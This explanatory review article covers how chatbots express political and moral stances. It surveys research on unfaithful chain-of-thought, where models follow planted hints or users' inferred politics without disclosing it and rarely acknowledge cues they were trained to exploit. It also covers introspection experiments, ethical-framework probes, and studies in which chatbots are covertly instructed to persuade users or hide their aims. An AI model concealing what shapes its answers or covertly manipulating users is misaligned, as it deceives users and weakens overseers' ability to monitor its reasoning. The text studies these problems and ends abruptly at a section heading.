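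The study suggests that models can recognise a neutral article without preferring it. Given three economic articles, the models identified the neutral one with 68% to 85% accuracy, measured against people's judgements. But when they chose a favourite among economic articles, they picked the neutral one only 27% to 40% of the time. Researchers could turn the experiment into a test of self-description by first asking a model to predict which party's articles it will prefer, then comparing that prediction with its choices.

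### Whose view is it?

A chatbot can also take a side without describing itself at all, by presenting a view as somebody else's. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, measure this with an attribution rate:

attribution rate = self-attributions ÷ (self-attributions + attributions to others)

A program counts phrases such as "I think" and "in my view" as self-attributions, and phrases such as "research shows" and "experts argue" as attributions to others. Suppose a chatbot writes:

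> Research shows that strict rent caps discourage building. Experts argue that the caps also reduce repairs. I think the city should build more homes instead.

The rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.33. If the chatbot deletes "I think", the rate falls to zero. If it instead writes "I think research shows" in the first sentence and leaves the rest unchanged, the rate rises to 0.5. The answer recommends the same policy in all three cases. The measure also ignores answers that contain none of the listed phrases.

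Liu and Ren therefore add a measure of content. Two other language models classify each sentence as a report of facts or other people's views, or as the speaker's own stance. Sentences on which they disagree don't count:

stance density = own-stance sentences ÷ (own-stance sentences + reporting sentences)

In the rent example, the density should be about 0.33 with or without "I think", because the last sentence takes a position either way.

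One study tested eight models on 104 questions, 20 of them about contested policies. Every model took more of a stance when asked for its own position than when asked what experts believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly changed its vocabulary, though, as its attribution rate rose by 0.47 and its stance density by only 0.09. When asked for their "take", most models expressed positions of their own without marking them as such, with attribution rates near zero but stance densities between 0.27 and 0.48.

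Stance density is harder to manipulate, but nobody has checked it against human judgements, and Liu and Ren didn't record how often the two judging models disagreed. The measure also can't detect a stance expressed entirely through other people's views. A chatbot that answered every question about rent caps by accurately quoting three economists who oppose them would score zero on both measures.

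## Can a model report the reasons behind its answer?

A chatbot that argues against rent caps will usually give reasons, such as that caps discourage building. A reader can judge whether those reasons are good, but it's much harder to tell whether they influenced the answer. The model could have reached its conclusion in some other way and then written a plausible argument for it, just as it can add a suitable citation to a sentence it wrote from memory.

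### Reasons given before and after a decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared chains of thought with explanations that models write after answering. They used 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. The researchers used one prompt that asked the models to reason and then decide, and another that asked them to decide and then explain.

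Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are outcome-based (consequentialist), such as saving the most lives or the people with the longest to live. The other eight are duty-based (deontological), such as treating everyone as equals or obeying the law. Samway and colleagues summarise the balance with one number:

gap = share of outcome-based reasons − share of duty-based reasons

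A gap of +1 means all the reasons are outcome-based, and −1 means they are all duty-based. The table gives averages across the models.

| What distinguishes the groups | Gap, reasons before the decision | Gap, reasons after the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| All dilemmas | +0.05 | +0.23 |

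The later reasons were more outcome-based than the earlier ones for every kind of dilemma. On average, the earlier reasons were mainly duty-based only for gender and social status, although the paper's abstract also describes the earlier reasoning as mainly duty-based. If every reason is either duty-based or outcome-based, about 53% of the earlier reasons and 62% of the later ones were outcome-based overall.

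Individual models varied a good deal. Samway and colleagues paired six models trained to reason at length with similar models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. These figures are all for reasons written before the decision:

| Ordinary model | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.09 | QwQ 32B | +0.18 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.23 | Qwen 3 32B, reasoning mode | −0.01 |
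| Qwen 3 30B | −0.04 | Qwen 3 30B, reasoning mode | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | +0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.12 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.09 | DeepSeek R1 | +0.05 |

Five of the six reasoning models relied more on outcomes than their counterparts did. Every model in the study also gave more outcome-based reasons when the groups differed in size. A label such as "this model reasons as a utilitarian" would therefore depend on the dilemma and on whether the model was in reasoning mode.

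Reasons that a model writes before deciding can affect its decision, because the model reads them when it decides. Reasons written afterwards can't have affected the decision, but they may still describe what did, so they aren't necessarily rationalisations. Samway and colleagues found that a model's earlier reasons were a better guide than its later ones to how often it saved the larger group, although they accept that this doesn't establish a cause.

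The comparison has a problem, however, because the two prompts led to different decisions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. The reasons may have changed partly because the models had different choices to explain. For example, the number of lives saved can't be a reason for saving one doctor instead of five criminals, but the doctor's future work can. A fairer test would ask the models, in a new conversation, to explain the decisions from the first prompt.

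Even reasons that a model writes before its answer can have little to do with its decision. In one response, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people reasoned that it might be slightly better to save the group with higher social standing, but then saved the homeless people. Gemini labelled this reasoning as favouring the underprivileged, the opposite of what the model had written. Such mistakes are probably not typical, since Gemini's labels matched human ones fairly well (an F1 of 0.82). However, nearly all the human labels came from one person, who read 64 responses.

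The two groups of reasons also overlap. Treating all people as equals counts as a duty, but it is also why a utilitarian would save five people instead of one. The models that appealed to equality most often were more likely to save the larger group.

### Planting a hint

A better way to test a stated reason is to give the model a cause that the researcher already knows about. The usual test works as follows:

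1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint added, such as "I think the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate that covers only the cases in which the hint worked:

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

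*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting cues, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

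Young's own figures, from March 2026, are mostly higher. Twelve open-weight models (which anyone can download) answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those they could have changed. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

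The kind of hint mattered too. The models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints in which the user suggested an answer, the kind most like a political conversation. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that openly rejects a bad influence may therefore not mention a useful one.

These rates are imprecise because they depend on a judgment about what counts as an acknowledgment. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints from users, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06), so the 53.9% could easily have been quite different with another method.

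Many users never read the reasoning, so they will see even fewer acknowledgments of the hint. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions may be too short to include such remarks.

### When the hint is the user's politics

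Exam questions have correct answers, so a model has an obvious reason not to rely on a hint. On contested questions, the more likely hint is information about the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this kind of hint in August 2026 on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters.

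In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model's input also indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative, either directly in a short summary or through raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as it might if an assistant had searched the user's files. Other scenarios use four more pairs of preferences, including utilitarian and deontological ethics.

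Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard for disclosure than earlier tests. The reasoning must record a decision to fit the answer to the user's politics, not just mention them. If 50 of 100 answers match the user's preference and the reasoning behind 30 of those records such a decision, the disclosure rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and 20 of the 100 answers match without disclosure.

All 15 models disclosed less when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it, and less when the information came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The 11 models that took a separate test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time, so they can read the material.

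Part of the gap could arise without any concealment if models ignore information from tools more often than information from users, because a model that ignores the information has no influence to disclose. Answers matched the user's preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on how the information arrived. Each scenario appears once with each side's preference, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match half the time. Comparing a model's answers to the same scenario with opposite preferences would show how many of the matches are real effects.

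Instructions didn't reliably help. A system prompt that asked the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven of the 15 models. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed matches became more common for information in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

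An assistant might read a user's email before answering a question about rent caps and learn that the user is a landlord. This evidence suggests that the assistant is less likely to disclose in its reasoning that it tailored the answer than if the user had written "I'm a landlord" in the question. This is a problem because the user is also less likely to realise that the assistant knows.

A planted hint can only reveal an influence that researchers have thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for "unverbalized biases", factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but never appear among its stated reasons. One example comes from Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

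### What makes a self-report grounded?

In the hint tests, researchers read the model's reasoning and look for a known influence. A model might also describe its own workings when asked. Such a self-report is grounded if the fact it describes caused the model to make it, but a report can be true without being grounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned that sentence in training, not because it examined its own structure.

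Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reserves the term "introspective awareness" for reports that meet two further conditions. The cause must act inside the model, so a model doesn't qualify if it writes three paragraphs against rent caps, reads them and concludes that it opposes rent caps. The model must also recognise its own state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate the concept of love inside a model and ask what it's thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because that has become the most likely next word, without first recognising the state.

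### Putting a thought into a model

To test for grounding, Lindsey changed the internal states of nine Claude models and checked whether their reports changed. For each of 50 words, such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's internal values when it was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average values for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's internal values while telling it that researchers might inject a thought into it and asking whether it detected one.

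A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word for it, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, had the highest success rate, about 20% at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

After an injection of "ocean", a model replied that it detected no injected thought, even though the concept had clearly affected its words: it added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

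Two checks rule out simple explanations. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so gave it a chance to talk about the concept. In a version where it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for reasons. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal values from before the reply, it answered that the word was intentional. The answer depended on the model's earlier internal state, which is evidence of some grounding, but the claim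 of intent was still false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

### A sense that something is wrong

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that these results don't establish introspection in a strong sense. In their view, the model's report must depend on something an observer couldn't work out from the input alone. It must also come from a representation of the model's own state, not just a reaction to that state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain internal values became unusually large. It would often be right, but few people would call that introspection.

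Lindsey's injections meet the first requirement, unlike experiments in which researchers derive labels from a model's internal values and ask the model to predict them. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels about as well as the model did.

Their main objection to Lindsey's experiment is that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that reports an injection whenever something seems odd would score well without recognising injections as such. To distinguish recognising an injection from noticing something odd, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. They used open-weight models because only Anthropic has the access needed to manipulate Claude's internal values.

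Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only options were "injection" and "no injection", but they also frequently reported an injection when the prompt alone had pushed them towards a concept. In a harder test that added a third option, manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the harder test.

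This is good evidence that success in the original experiment could come from a general sense that something is wrong. It's less clear that this explanation applies to Claude, which also had to name the injected concept. Still, a model that mistakes an instruction for a change inside itself can't be trusted to report whether its view on rent caps came from its system prompt or its training.

### Asking where the change is

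In later experiments, models must locate a change as well as detect it. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed with the objections in mind. The model reads a text with ten labelled words, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The text is the same in both cases. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and only the first word of its reply counts, so it can't pick up clues from its own writing. The table gives percentages, averaged over six ways of labelling the words.

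| Model | Right word after an injection | "None" without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 | 88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 54 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 63 |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Replacing a word in the text with the concept's name, without injecting anything, seldom led the models to pick it. Injecting random patterns of the same size didn't work either. But the results depend on the format. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama wrongly reported a change in 87% of the trials without one. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round, so the scores would be lower for randomly chosen concepts.

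The researchers then traced the reports to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and another helps select the place it reports. When they redirected the second group towards a different word, the models tended to name that word instead. This is strong evidence that internal changes cause the reports.

Zou and colleagues and Singh and colleagues partly disagree about how to define introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal and causes the report in the right way. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the state as its own, which locating an injection doesn't provide.

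Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, raise a different concern, that the task may be too easy. They injected patterns into one of nine sentences while OLMo 3 32B read them. The model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, reached 99.1%. The probe also scored 37.2% on an untrained network with random parameters. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to detect.

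The model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected a pattern of the same strength six layers later. Early in training, the model did no better than chance, even though the probe was already 98.3% accurate. Information can therefore be present in a model, and easy to extract, long before the model can report it.

None of this comes very close to explaining an opinion. An injected pattern is an artificial disturbance, and in Rubin and colleagues' experiment it was four times as large as the model's typical internal values. But whatever inclines a model against rent caps is part of its normal operation, so the model may have nothing unusual to notice.

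### Learning a preference before being able to describe it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a paper from October 2026, tested reports about something more like an opinion. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might choose between hotels that differ in price, noise and three other respects. A random weight between −100 and 100 determines how much each attribute matters:

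score of an option = sum of (weight × attribute value, scaled from 0 to 1)

Suppose price has a weight of −100, noise has a weight of −20 and the other attributes are equal. A hotel with a scaled price of 0.8 and noise of 0.1 scores −80 − 2 = −82. A second hotel, with a price of 0.5 and noise of 0.9, scores −50 − 18 = −68, so the character prefers the second hotel. The model saw only choices like this during training and was never shown the weights.

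The researchers then asked the model, in separate conversations, to make new choices and to state how heavily it weighed each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The researchers compared the stated weights with those implied by the model's choices. The table shows the average correlations for Qwen 3 32B, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training step | Choices against the intended preferences | Self-report against the model's own choices |
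| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model had mostly learned the preferences but described them badly. By step 3,000, its choices had improved a little and its descriptions had improved a lot, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. The smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their preferences. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up with descriptions that correlated negatively with their choices, a result that Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

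Gemma 4 31B also learned to describe its preferences, but without a long period of inaccurate reports. The Qwen model's delay largely disappeared when it could reason before answering.

To see whether the accurate reports were grounded, the researchers looked at which parts of the added training affected the choices and which affected the reports. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose equally well but only one described its preferences accurately. On a measure of overlap where 1 means the same parts matter equally for choosing and reporting, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. In the accurate models, the learned preferences were also in earlier layers, perhaps where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could use them.

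This suggests that accurate reports and choices share a cause, as grounding requires. But scores varied too much within each group for the measure to be used to certify an individual model. The preferences, which consisted of five weights and a fixed formula, were also far simpler than a political outlook.

A developer who stops training a model once its behaviour looks right may end up with a model like the one at step 1,000, which acts on a preference it can't describe. Developers who want models to disclose what influences them should therefore test self-reports separately from behaviour, and repeat those tests after every round of training.

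Developers could instead train the model directly to report its preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training improved the reports. But the model might only learn to repeat a sentence, and would keep repeating it even if its preferences changed. A developer could check for this by training the model to report some preferences and testing it on others it has never had to describe.

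Even if a model passed the test, that would show only that it can accurately describe its general tendencies. Singh and colleagues note that such reports may come from stored knowledge about the model, not from monitoring a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge may be enough to support a report like "I generally favour market solutions", but it isn't enough to explain why the model gave one particular answer.

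### Looking for ethical theories inside models

If models can't reliably report their reasons, researchers might try to read those reasons from the models' internal activations. A claim such as "I weighed the consequences" would be easier to check if utilitarian and duty-based thinking produced different activations.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used moral questions divided into five parts: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. For each part, they trained a probe to predict the correct answers from a model's internal activations, then tested it on the other four. If models represented only a general sense of right and wrong, each probe should work about equally well on all five parts.

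The probes didn't. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue questions, while the commonsense probe was right on 51% of the justice questions, about the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the theories have distinct but entangled representations. They also measured how strongly two probes disagreed about a question:

conflict = difference between the two probes' predictions × confidence of the less confident probe

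If the deontology probe gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the utilitarian probe gives it 0.2, the difference is 0.7. A probe's confidence is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and rises to 1 at a probability of 0 or 1, so the utilitarian probe is the less confident one, at 0.6. Multiplying the difference by this lower confidence gives a conflict score of 0.42. Models gave more varied answers to questions with higher conflict scores, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.36. But hard questions may cause both the conflict and the varied answers, and the researchers didn't control for difficulty.

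The researchers' own later checks considerably weaken the main result. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning often changed the probes' predictions, so the probes were partly detecting wording typical of each part of the question set. Shifting the models' internal numerical values in the directions the probes had found changed whether the models preferred option A or option B, but didn't make their moral judgements more accurate. The probes may have separated five styles of question more than five theories of ethics. For now, the probes can't confirm that a model which cites consequences actually weighed them.

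### Arguing for any theory on request

The reasons in an answer are even less informative if a model can argue equally well from any theory. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, October 2026) shows how training can encourage this. The researchers paired 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* with each of five ethical theories, including Kantian deontology, utilitarianism and care ethics. Gemma 4 4B wrote eight arguments for each combination, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged best.

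The model learned to argue every theory in what the researchers call "one confident register". Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and concessions such as "even if" became rarer. Of the 101 style features the researchers tracked, 86% changed in the same direction under all five theories. The theories themselves didn't become more prominent. When the model argued as a Kantian, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000.

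Its judgement didn't improve to match its confidence. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of cases, down from 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and on a small model, so larger models may respond differently.

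The training also weakened the connection between the model's reasoning and its answers. The researchers applied the reward only to the visible answer, to avoid distorting the reasoning. The overlap in vocabulary between the reasoning and the answer fell by 35%, whereas it rose by 4% when the reward applied to both. Shared words are only a rough sign of shared reasons, but the answer now included less of what the model had written while reasoning.

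## How do viewpoint labels affect readers?

A viewpoint label should help readers decide how much weight to give an answer. If a chatbot labels its argument against rent caps "free-market economics", a tenant may look for arguments in favor of caps. But the tenant may also stop reading at the label and miss a good point about how caps affect repairs.

Most experiments measure only how far people's opinions move, which isn't enough to tell whether a label helped. Suppose a sound argument and a weak one each move readers by 10 points on a 100-point scale without labels. If labeling them cuts both shifts to 5 points, readers have become harder to persuade but no better at judging arguments. They have become better judges if it cuts the weak argument's shift to 3 points and leaves the sound argument's at 10.

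### Slanted chatbots without labels

A label can protect readers only from a slant that would otherwise influence them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a GPT-3.5 chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

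Noticing the slant didn't seem to protect people. Of those who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased, and it had influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. People who said they knew more than most about AI were less affected in some comparisons, but clearly so only for Democrats' opinions on conservative topics. Both findings are correlations from fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from noticing. Participants also judged the chatbot only after talking to it, when it had already influenced them.

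In a larger experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, and they detected no effect when the same models had no such instructions. Familiarity with language models made no difference. This doesn't support the hint that knowledge of AI protects people, although people who often use chatbots don't necessarily understand them. This evidence suggests that a landlords' association's secret instruction should worry readers more than the mild default lean found in questionnaires.

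Even a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade may have little effect in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

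This doesn't show that openness makes persuasion stronger. The open conversation was entirely about persuasion, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The two groups therefore differed in how much argument they heard as well as in how open it was. No group used the slanted chatbot with a label, so the experiment can't show what disclosure would have changed. The results do suggest that, on this one policy, there was little influence for a label to prevent. A chatbot with a fixed lean might also have a different effect, because it would agree with many of its users instead of arguing against all of them.

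### Telling people which way a chatbot leans

Few experiments have told people about a chatbot's political leaning and then measured the effect. The closest is DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They cite only one earlier study of whether perceived neutrality affects a model's persuasiveness, and that study measured people's beliefs about neutrality without trying to change them.

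The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, participants saw one of three notices or none. The table shows how far their agreement with the belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

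| Notice | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased despite its makers' efforts | No significant difference from no notice | |
| ChatGPT's training data leans towards the party you oppose | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

The last column compares each fall with the fall in the group that saw no notice:

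persuasion lost = 1 − (fall with notice ÷ fall without notice) = 1 − (0.86 ÷ 1.20) ≈ 28%

The strongest notice also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. If the economists are right, the notice made a truthful correction less effective.

The experiment also suggests what a wrong label does. Republicans read that ChatGPT had a liberal skew, while Democrats read that it had a conservative one. Both labels can't accurately describe its overall lean, and since most models lean left by default, the Democrats' label was probably less accurate. Yet the estimated effect was larger among Democrats, though the difference between the parties could easily be chance. Three rounds of conversation evidently weren't enough for people to recognize a wrong label.

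Participants who saw the strongest notice wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't measurably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the notice prompted people to defend their party's side. These participants were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so a label could discourage people from seeking opposing views from AI later.

These notices were about the whole chatbot, and none said it favoured the participant's own party. A label on the answer, such as "most academic economists hold this view", would have been more informative and might have had the opposite effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) proposes labelling individual claims with terms like "Equity frame" or "Security frame". The study's chatbots argued from particular values without telling users and shifted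 attitudes on contentious policies, but the experiment didn't test the labels.

### Disclosing an intention to persuade

A chatbot's instructions may matter more to readers than its leaning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that represented a campaign for one of 60 policies. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the on-screen disclosure varied.

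| Disclosure | Average rise in support (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The first label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. In every group, 98% or 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. People who saw the fuller disclosure learned which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had been instructed to hide its aim. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

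Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure made people resist. Perhaps people resisted mainly because they learned that the chatbot was hiding something. If so, an honest campaign would lose less influence by disclosing its aims. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas people outside an experiment could read the disclosure and leave.

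A much vaguer warning can work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the chatbots' influence by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The pooled reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side their chatbot would take made no significant further difference. Trust in AI in general hardly changed.

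This general warning worked and DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice didn't, perhaps because of the wording. Their notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, while the warning said that a model may have a motive. People may discount a speaker with a motive more than one with a flaw. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since Orchinik and Rand's first experiment also used GPT-4.1. But the topics differed, and neither study compared the two texts directly. If the wording is the reason, "a landlords' association told this chatbot to argue against rent caps" should affect readers more than "this chatbot may be biased".

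Disclosure may matter less when the facts are mostly on one side. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version and by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

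People who knew the chatbot's aim still responded to its evidence, which is how a good disclosure should work. But only 132 people received the disclosure, and the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. The results are compatible with a 28% loss, as in the economics experiment. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to learn how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI without losing the benefits of accurate AI. To test whether a label does this, an experiment would have to attach it to both sound and weak arguments.

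### Notices that a text came from AI

Far more research covers notices that AI wrote a text. It is only indirect evidence about viewpoint labels, since "AI-generated" doesn't name a viewpoint.

AI-authorship labels seem to affect readers' trust more than their opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages that named an AI author, a human expert or no author. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, over 1,500 Americans took part, and the messages moved their views by almost 10 points. The AI label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label on a news article about a proposed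 policy made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but didn't change support for the policy.

A survey that asks only whether people trust labelled answers could mislead, because readers may say they trust a text less and still be persuaded by it.

Some studies even suggest that people resist AI less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an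 opposing position when they thought AI had presented it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued more when they heard that the AI favoured the other party. A political label may give people a reason to argue, whereas the label "AI-generated" may not. But arguing more doesn't necessarily make readers better judges, because they can argue against a sound point as easily as a weak one.

### Citations and coloured badges

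Listing sources can increase readers' trust even if readers learn little from the list about how the text was produced. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) reviews a study in which readers trusted news articles less when a label said that AI had produced them, although they rated the articles as accurate and fair. Disclosing the sources reduced this loss of trust. This is indirect evidence about chatbots' citations, and the study doesn't separate readers who checked the sources from those who only saw that sources were listed.

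He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans fact-checking chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets. Each citation had a blue or red badge for the outlet's leaning, and readers could hover over it to see a summary of the article. Readers' trust in a headline changed significantly after the chatbot checked it, even when the verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

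Almost 96% of the chatbots' first replies contained a citation, so most of the wrong verdicts presumably had citations too. The citations and badges evidently didn't stop people from following those verdicts. But both chatbots had them, so the experiment can't show whether or how they affected trust. Showing people the same answers with and without links, and recording who opens them, would settle this.

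### What can go wrong

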